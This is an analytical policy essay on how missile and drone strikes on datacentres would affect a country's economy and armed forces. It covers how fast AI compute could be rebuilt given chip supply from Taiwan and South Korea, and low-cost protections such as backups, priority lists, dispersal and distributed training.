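These figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured σ for a whole country's compute, and 0.5 and 0.2 are only two plausible values. The formula also leaves out stocks and repairs, so it fits a period of weeks or months better than the first day or the third year.

The table still shows which unknowns matter. If nine-tenths of the compute is gone and σ is 0.5, raising the cost share from 0.5% to 5% increases the loss from 4% to 31%. If σ is 0.2, even the lowest cost share gives a loss of 63%, so a government can't assume the loss would be small because computing is a small part of the economy.

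Spare capacity changes the result most for the smaller attack. Suppose the country normally uses only 60 of its 100 units of compute. An attack that destroys 50 units leaves 50, five-sixths of what the country was using. With a cost share of 2% and σ at 0.2, output falls by only 0.5%, instead of the 6% it would fall without spare capacity. If the attack destroys 90 units, the country has a sixth of what it was using, and output still falls by 56%.

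### Where better numbers could come from

The cost share is the easiest of the three to estimate. Worldwide cloud revenue is about $670 billion a year, or a little over half a percent of world output. Counting organisations' own server rooms and the computers that internet companies run for themselves would raise the figure. It would also be higher if AI companies charged what their services cost, since several sell them at a loss. So 2% may be high for the world today, but it is reasonable for a country that relies heavily on computing.

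Prices are not much help in estimating σ. The price of getting a given task done by AI has fallen steeply for years, so the data show how firms behave when AI gets cheaper, not what they would do if most of it disappeared. Accidents such as the AWS and CrowdStrike failures are more relevant. They showed that some businesses have no substitute for the failed systems in the first few hours, but both were too short to show what workarounds people would find in a month.

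Drills would provide better evidence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants American commanders to hold war games in which datacentres or regional power grids fail. A ministry or an insurer could go further by switching off its AI in a few randomly chosen offices for two weeks and comparing their output with that of the other offices. The test would not show the effects of every supplier and customer failing at the same time, so it would make replacing AI look easier than it would be in a war. But it would at least identify the offices that could no longer work without AI.

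Providers seldom publish how much spare capacity they have. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, only around $2 billion of it on running models for customers. Most of the rest went on research and training, which a government could suspend in an emergency to free computing capacity for users. The share that could be freed this way will shrink if customers' use grows faster than research.

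All three numbers can change as a country adopts AI. When AI replaces staff, the country spends more of its money on compute, which raises the cost share, and fewer people remain who could do the work without AI, which lowers σ. Both changes make a large strike more damaging.

### What the armed forces would lose

A weapon with a model on board would keep working. Some Ukrainian drones carry a small computer that recognises a target and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres after jamming has cut the pilot's signal. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered 33,000 such kits for Ukraine from Auterion. Engineers have to retrain the models as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage, but the models are small, so a few workstations may be enough.

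Planning and intelligence are more exposed. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, cites news reports that American forces used Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the attacks on Iran. An Iranian news agency said Iran had deliberately struck the Bahrain site because it supported enemy forces. AWS declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any American military work.

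An opinion article in CyberScoop cites a New York Times report that AI is "totally integrated" into American intelligence gathering. An army could still fight without these tools, but its effectiveness would depend on how many staff it had kept. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a software system called Maven, could match the targeting work of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If Maven failed, those 20 people working at the 2003 rate could do about 1% of the job. The true loss would be smaller, because the corps has other officers who could help and front-line units choose many targets themselves. But training the missing 1,980 specialists would take a long time.

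Distant servers can also keep a headquarters working when its buildings are threatened. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ukraine quickly moved intelligence and targeting data to the cloud when Russian missiles threatened its command sites, and carried on with little disruption. Defense.info describes another alternative to fixed buildings, a "tactical data center" that AWS offers with the weapons maker Anduril. Such equipment couldn't replace a large campus, but it might keep a headquarters' most important software running.

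Nuclear forces depend on public datacentres least of all. The United States has separate warning satellites, radars and communication links for them, and aircraft that can take over from destroyed command posts. Some of its missile command equipment used floppy disks until 2019. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

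Losing AI in the middle of a crisis could still lead officers to misread an attack, if they use it to interpret warning data or judge an enemy's intentions. A strike big enough to destroy most of a large country's datacentres would also involve many missiles, which the defender might mistake for the start of a nuclear war.

An attacker would still have to expect retaliation. A nuclear state could fire from its submarines after losing every datacentre on land. A state without nuclear weapons could use the missiles it already had, as Iran did in 2026 after losing its leader. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might one day make nuclear retaliation impossible. If they are right, a state facing a rival with superintelligence would be in danger, and losing its own datacentres would be only part of its problem.

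In the first weeks, a large strike would mainly slow an army's decisions. Once stocks ran down, it might also run short of weapons if arms factories couldn't design parts, order materials or schedule deliveries without their computers.

### Whether an economy run by AI would be easy to decapitate

Some years from now, a country might rely on AI systems to plan freight, approve payments, run most factories and maintain their own software, with few people who remember how to do any of it. The bombing theorists of the 1930s would have considered it an ideal target. The loss of compute would affect every industry on the same day, whereas the loss of bearings in 1943 affected only the firms that needed them. The systems that organise repairs would fail too, much as German locomotives in 1945 lacked the coal they needed to fetch more coal.

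The computing might also be concentrated in very few places. The Modern War Institute article describes American plans for single campuses of seven to eleven gigawatts. The largest would use more than twice as much power as all of Russia's datacentres combined.

If compute made up 20% of such a country's costs and σ were still 0.2, losing half its compute would cut output by 29%, and losing nine-tenths would cut output by 85%. A RAND paper of July 2026 warns that in some futures a nation's survival could depend on its ability to recover from disruption. The paper is about disruption caused by AI itself, but a country would need many of the same preparations against a strike.

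Modern economies already depend on electricity as widely as this one would depend on AI, and datacentres need electricity too. Attackers put 85% or more of the generating capacity of North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq out of action, but all three states went on governing, partly because people could still do a lot without power. A country that had let its manual skills disappear would have less to fall back on and would depend more on saving some of its computing.

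A state that relies on AI may not need to save much from a strike. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The file fits on a portable drive, so a government can keep copies in many places. One server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has 1,536 gigabytes of fast memory, which is enough to run the model. We assume that such a server can answer 200 people at once and uses 14 kilowatts.

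| Users | Active at once | Servers needed | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 officials asking questions, a tenth at a time | 5,000 | 25 | 0.35 MW |
| 50,000 officials with five AI agents each, working all day | 250,000 | 1,250 | 17.5 MW |
| 20 million office workers asking questions, a tenth at a time | 2 million | 10,000 | 140 MW |

The first group's servers would fit in a basement, with a diesel generator outside. The second group has the same number of officials but needs fifty times as many servers, because agents that do the work themselves run constantly. Rationing compute to vital uses would therefore protect a country well while AI mostly advises people, but rationing becomes harder once AI does most of the vital work.

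A saved model also needs data and connections. A copy that can plan freight is little use if the records of trucks and warehouses are gone, or if the software that sends orders to drivers ran in a destroyed building. Someone must have decided in advance who gets the surviving servers. During Ukraine's power cuts, engineers could keep a hospital's line switched on, but a cloud provider may not know which of its customers is a waterworks.

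Local hardware would help with simpler tasks. Many laptops and some phones can run small models without a network, which is enough to translate a letter or summarise a report. A factory can keep a server on site for its robots. A strike on large campuses would do little harm to scattered machines like these, but they are too slow and too hard to link together to run the campuses' biggest models.

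Computing in allied countries is a much larger reserve for most states. AWS said that most of its Gulf customers were able to resume work in other regions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Foreign firms can also supply software. Ukraine's ministries of defence, economy and education use products from the American company Palantir, according to CSIS. Both depend on working cables. Kahn reports that 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

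Allies could do much less for the United States. Of every 100 units of AI compute added since 2022, the United States has about 72, China about 10 and all other countries together about 18. A country with one unit that lost nine-tenths of it could rent a replacement abroad without most other users noticing. If the United States lost nine-tenths of its share, it would have about 7 units left. Even if every country except China gave it all their AI compute, it would have about 25, roughly a third of what it had before.

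## Rebuilding and protecting computing capacity

A country that can't borrow enough compute from its allies has to wait for new chips. For AI computing the wait could be short, because factories now make AI chips so fast that next year's deliveries should exceed all those already running. In a war, though, the chips, buildings and power equipment would all have to be ready on time.

### Replacement time on paper

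Suppose a country has 100 units of AI compute and its stock triples every year, so suppliers are due to deliver 200 more over the next year. An enemy destroys all 100 but spares the chip factories and the buildings meant for the new machines. The country is back to 100 units once half of the 200 have arrived. Because deliveries speed up during the year, that takes about seven and a half months, not six.

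More generally, let K be the stock on the day of the strike, f the fraction the enemy destroys, and g the factor by which the stock was due to grow each year. Without a strike the stock after t years would be K × g^t, so suppliers would have delivered K × (g^t − 1) by then. After a strike, the surviving machines and those same deliveries add up to

K × (1 − f) + K × (g^t − 1) = K × (g^t − f)

This equals K again when g^t = 1 + f, which gives

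t = ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(g)

If the country loses everything, f is 1 and the answer is ln(2) ÷ ln(g), the time the stock would have taken to double anyway. If g is 3, that is 0.63 years.

| Yearly growth (g) | 10% lost | 50% lost | 90% lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 months | 4.4 months | 7.0 months | 7.6 months |
| 2.5 | 1.2 months | 5.3 months | 8.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 2 | 1.7 months | 7.0 months | 11 months | 12 months |
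| 1.5 | 2.8 months | 12 months | 19 months | 21 months |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and suggests it will grow two- to threefold in 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so the second row is the best current guess. Epoch AI also sees signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. Spending on AI chips and datacentres is already close to $1 trillion a year and may not keep rising, in which case the lower rows would fit better.

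Returning to the old level is a modest standard. If g is 2.5 and the country loses all 100 units, it has 150 units after a year instead of the planned 250, and 525 after two years instead of 625. It stays 100 units short permanently, but that gap falls from 40% of the planned stock after one year to 16% after two.

The formula also gives a slower recovery for ordinary servers, which most employers would miss more than AI chips. If a country's stock of these servers grew by 20% a year, replacing all of it would take 3.8 years. The real figure would be lower, because manufacturers also build machines to replace worn-out ones, and after a strike those would add to the stock. But the fast recovery in the table applies only to AI chips.

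### Whether the chips would arrive

The formula assumes that every planned delivery arrives. If only a share c of them does, it becomes

t = ln(1 + f ÷ c) ÷ ln(g)

and even this assumes that deliveries go on growing. A government that has lost chip suppliers would be lucky to get any growth. The next table shows how long a country would take to replace a 90% loss with g at 2.5. In the last column, deliveries stay at the given share of their pace on the day of the strike.

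| Planned deliveries that arrive | If deliveries keep growing | If deliveries stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| all | 8 months | 12 months |
| half | 13 months | 2 years |
| a quarter | 20 months | 4 years |
| a tenth | 30 months | almost 10 years |

Chips already on their way would help at first. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. By the end of 2025 buyers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The rest were in transit or waiting to be installed. The AI industry has three to six months of chips in this pipeline, much as German industry had months of bearings in its pipeline in 1943.

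After that, the supply depends mainly on Taiwan and South Korea. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the three scarcest parts of an AI processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC supplies two of them, the silicon wafers and the packaging that joins the pieces together. The third is high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. The US government wants American factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term, but Taiwanese officials have called a shift of that size impossible.

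A war over Taiwan is the war most likely to bring large strikes on American or Chinese datacentres, and it would probably cut off the supply of chips at the same time. The formula's assumptions would then all fail at once. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics estimate that such a war would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output, partly because it would cut access to logic chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and business people looked for ways to cope with losing Taiwan's chips and generally found no good short-term options.

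China would be worse off. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Smuggling has filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the country's total, had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Smuggling would be much harder in a war.

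Even in peacetime, a shortage of one component can hold up the rest. Demand from AI companies has made memory scarce, and Deloitte reports that prices of ordinary computer memory rose about fourfold between September and November 2025. According to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*, TSMC later held $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors because Apple couldn't get enough memory to go with them. Memory makers have little spare capacity, so a country rebuilding after a strike would have to outbid other buyers. A rich government could probably do that, leaving less memory for phones.

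A small country could replace lost computing capacity much more easily than a superpower could. If it had 1% of the world's AI compute and lost 90% of that, replacing it would take about 0.6% of the next year's world deliveries, or roughly two days' worth. It would need suppliers willing to sell to it and a site with power for the machines.

### Buildings and power

Planned chip deliveries have buildings assigned to them, so a country wouldn't need to rebuild the ruined datacentres first. If the enemy also hit the construction sites, the chips would pile up in warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale datacentre takes about 2.1 years to build, so new compute would take that long to come online, however fast the chips arrived.

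People can work faster in an emergency. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI fitted 100,000 chips into a disused factory in Memphis in about four months, partly by bringing in portable gas turbines for power. The company had an intact building and a working supply chain, and it was not under attack, but the project shows that a government willing to accept improvised buildings could cut the two years considerably.

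Power equipment may be harder to get quickly. In recent years buyers of large transformers have often waited two years or more. There is also a queue for gas turbines. ServerNews reports that orders at GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, have reached $197 billion as datacentre companies buy turbines. A strike may burn the server halls but leave the substation standing. Rebuilding on the same site would then avoid the wait for a new grid connection, though the enemy would already know the location.

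### Blockade, sanctions and a second strike

A blockade would be less effective against chips than it was against Japan's oil, because chips can be flown in. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so sixteen large freight aircraft could carry the roughly 1,600 tonnes of servers needed for 100,000 chips. Electrical transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes each and usually travel by sea. Taiwan itself would be more vulnerable to a blockade than its customers, because it imports nearly all its fuel and its chip factories use a lot of electricity.

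Sanctions prevent Russia from legally buying Nvidia's AI chips, and ordinary servers are hard to get too. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Yandex would have to buy through several channels, some abroad, and that other companies in the market thought it nearly impossible to get servers in large numbers before the end of the year. They expected the extra demand to push already rising prices higher.

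Russia needs about six months to replace part of one company's equipment, while by the formula the United States could replace nearly all its AI compute in about eight months if its suppliers kept delivering. But access to chips doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. Six months after Iran's strikes, Amazon, one of the world's biggest buyers of servers, had given no date for reopening its Gulf sites.

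The formula is least reliable when strikes are repeated. Suppose a country starts with 100 units, g is 2.5, and every planned delivery arrives. The table compares one strike that destroys half the stock with a strike of the same severity at the start of every quarter.

| End of quarter | No strike | One strike | A strike every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 76 | 76 |
| 2 | 158 | 108 | 70 |
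| 3 | 199 | 149 | 76 |
| 4 | 250 | 200 | 89 |

After one strike, the country passes its old level in the second quarter and ends the year with twice the capacity it started with. After four strikes, it still has fewer than 100 units, despite receiving 150 new ones. The attacker has to find and hit half of everything each time, including the newest sites, which is very hard to do against a large country. But the German fuel plants did fail under repeated attacks.

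### Cheap measures

Governments and companies have adopted or proposed many kinds of protection since the strikes of 2026, at vastly different prices. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cost | Delay before it helps | Damage it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups by default | low | days | lost data |
| Copies abroad | low for data alone | weeks or months | lost data, and lost service if machines are ready |
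| Priority lists | very low | months | loss of vital services while compute is short |
| Manual procedures | staff time | months | the first days or weeks of an outage |
| Spare transformers | moderate | up to several years | long repairs |
| Undisclosed sites | low | immediate, but may not last | accurate strikes |
| More regions | high for the provider | one to three years | lost service |
| Underground halls | very high | years | destruction of a few vital systems |
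| Air defence | very high, and continuing | months or years | the number of hits |

Backups give the most protection for the money. Before the memory shortage, big cloud providers typically charged a little over $20 a month to store a terabyte ready for use, and about $1 a month to store it in an archive that takes hours to retrieve data from. At those rates, a second copy of the 858 terabytes the South Korean government lost would have cost about $20,000 a month, or under $1,000 a month in the archive.

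Yandex's new backup default fits this logic, but customers can refuse it, and older virtual machines may remain unprotected. Compulsory backups would make sense for hospitals, courts and payment companies, because the people they serve suffer when records are lost. The rule should also require the copy to be kept at a distant site.

To keep its service running as well, the pensions office could put six servers in each of two distant regions and survive the loss of either. It would pay for twelve servers instead of the nine it needs to survive the loss of one zone, plus the charge for sending data between regions. The service would also slow down if the office waited for the distant region to confirm every change, because a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and back. If the office doesn't wait, a strike can erase the last few seconds of changes. A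 pensions office can tolerate that loss, but a bank may have trouble working out who paid whom.

Priority lists cost almost nothing, but someone has to write them before the emergency, and it is easy to leave something out. After the third Yandex strike, two Russian federal systems for veterinary checks and pesticide tracking went into emergency mode, according to The Insider. The agency in charge blamed a regional power cut. Russian food companies need electronic veterinary certificates to ship meat and milk, though few officials would have put veterinary paperwork near the top of a list.

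Such a list is most useful when a lot of computing capacity is used for unimportant work. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and outside estimates suggested that around half of Meta's compute was used to choose which posts and advertisements people see. If those machines survived, they could run AI for tens of millions of office workers. The government would need legal power to take them over, and engineers would need to have practised switching them to the new work.

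Staff also need to practise manual procedures. If a ministry's staff worked without computers for two days a year, the drills would take about 1% of their time, and they would find out which forms no longer exist.

Spare transformers are cheap compared with the datacentres they protect. At the price of the United Arab Emirates' new AI campus, about $30 billion for the first gigawatt, a 100-megawatt datacentre would cost about $3 billion. A $5 million spare transformer would add less than 0.2% to that, and could save a two-year wait for a replacement if bombs wrecked the original. The spare should be stored away from the datacentre, and companies whose equipment uses the same voltages could share a pool of spares.

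### What the UAE plans to change

The UAE is the clearest case of a state redesigning its AI computing after an attack. It had planned a single five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, covering 26 square kilometres and built with American companies. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the project will now probably become a network of datacentres across the country. The report relies on six unnamed people, including an American official and industry executives.

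They said officials were considering putting some halls underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces', inside mountains. The new design includes interceptors against drones and missiles, and equipment to jam drones. It would probably also use blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first gigawatt would go ahead mostly as planned, with some added protection, so about a fifth of the capacity would still be in one place. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

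The plan is hard to judge because Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would affect its cost or schedule. Spreading the datacentres across more sites should help, because Iran would need many more missiles to do the same damage. Every site would still be within range, though, since the whole of the UAE lies just across the Gulf from Iran. The Emirati customers who kept working in March had copies in regions abroad, and more sites within the UAE would not be a substitute for those copies.

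Dispersal also makes air defence more expensive. Suppose a battery of interceptors costs $1 billion and can defend one site. Defending a one-gigawatt campus that costs $30 billion would add about 3% to its cost. If the same capacity were split among ten sites too far apart to share a battery, defending them all would add a third. Interceptors are also scarce, as the first two weeks of the war in Iran showed. Most scattered sites would therefore have to rely on jammers, guns and concrete, which work better against drones than against ballistic missiles.

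Underground halls suit small systems. The Straits Times notes that companies already run datacentres in old mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. The 25 servers that could answer queries from 5,000 officials at once use 0.35 megawatts, and a mine could probably get rid of that much heat. A one-gigawatt campus produces almost 3,000 times as much, and its cooling towers and power lines would have to stay on the surface, where a missile can reach them. It therefore makes sense to bury small systems such as the land register and leave most AI computing above ground.

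Serhii Koretskyi, Ukraine's prime minister, described much the same approach in September. In Texty.org.ua's *Росія б’є по дата-центрах України* (2026), he said that some systems should be underground, some in the cloud, some abroad, and some in all three. He said the only general rule was to plan for the worst case.

### Hiding datacentres

Yandex's new availability zones are secret, according to *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* (Tom's Hardware). *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026) reports that the company also took down its web page about its supercomputers and blurred its datacentres on its own satellite maps. An archived copy of the page was still online. Russia's government had started a confidential register of the country's datacentres in March, seven months before the first strike on Yandex.

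Secrecy is cheap and may gain some time. A large site is hard to hide for long because it needs heavy power lines, gives off heat that satellites can detect, and employs builders and drivers who talk. In April, for example, Iran published a video with a map of the UAE campus and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." A small server room in an ordinary office block is easier to hide.

Secrecy also forces customers to trust the provider about how far apart its zones are. The pensions office can't tell whether two secret zones are 500 kilometres apart or on the same street. An independent auditor could check the distances without publishing the addresses.

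### Keeping data at home

Many governments require companies to store citizens' data inside the country to keep it from foreign courts and spies, but this also keeps the data within an enemy's range. Russia has such a law, and according to Feoktistov the state can also seize a datacentre owner's business if the owner fails to protect it from drones. Owners there must protect the data but may not move it abroad, although that protection worked best in Ukraine and the Gulf.

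The law is only part of Russia's problem. Russia spans eleven time zones, and the law still allowed companies to keep copies in eastern Siberia, where they would be far harder to hit than near Moscow. Yet a market source cited by Feoktistov says 80 to 90% of commercial datacentre capacity is in the European part of the country, mostly in Moscow and St Petersburg, where the customers are.

Smaller countries don't have that option. Herzinger describes an American military cloud tender that requires providers to keep datacentres at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids, compared with the 60 miles or less between AWS zones. Estonia is a little over 200 miles across, so it would have to keep at least one copy abroad to get that much separation.

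Herzinger argues that encryption reduces the conflict, because a state can keep the keys at home and store the encrypted data anywhere. This works well for backups, which the host can't read, but less well for running services, because software normally has to decrypt data to use it and the host can still switch off the machines. A sensible compromise is to allow encrypted copies of everything abroad but only essential services to run there, with more than one host where possible.

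### Why training is harder to spread out than inference

Datacentre capacity is becoming more concentrated. The computing power of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the power of 1.5 million H100 chips. That is still less than a tenth of the world's AI compute, so at current growth the world could replace it with under a month's chip deliveries, though the loss would be much more serious for its owner.

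Companies build such large sites mainly for training. Running a finished model is easy to spread across many sites, because each request is separate. A server in Norway can answer one person while a server in Spain answers another, without the two needing to communicate. If the Norwegian server is destroyed, new requests go to the one in Spain.

In training, all the chips work on the same model. Each group of chips takes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their results, update the model and repeat the process many thousands of times. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of changes at two bytes each comes to two terabytes. Sending that over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If the calculation for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend 94% of their time waiting.

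Engineers have two main ways round this. One is a much faster link. With a hundred times the capacity, the exchange takes 1.6 seconds and the chips sit idle about 14% of the time, or less if they send results while they calculate. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had linked new AI datacentres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, with a dedicated network so that the two sites could train models together. Large companies can afford such links, but fibre across open country is easy to cut.

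The other way is to exchange results less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In the example above, the chips would work for 5,000 seconds between 160-second exchanges, and would wait only 3% of the time. In the team's tests with eight groups of chips, the method did as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. It also still worked when some of the groups dropped out, as could happen in an attack.

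Those first tests used models with at most 400 million parameters. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with ten billion parameters on machines in three continents, and kept the chips busy 83% of the time. It used at most 112 chips at once, and the run took thousands of times less computing than training the largest models of 2025.

Training is also becoming easier to disperse. Developers increasingly improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers. Producing the attempts is inference, so distant machines can do it and send back only the text. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way, using computers around the world. The machines that update the model still need fast links to one another, but they make up a smaller share of the computing capacity and would be easier to protect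 or duplicate.
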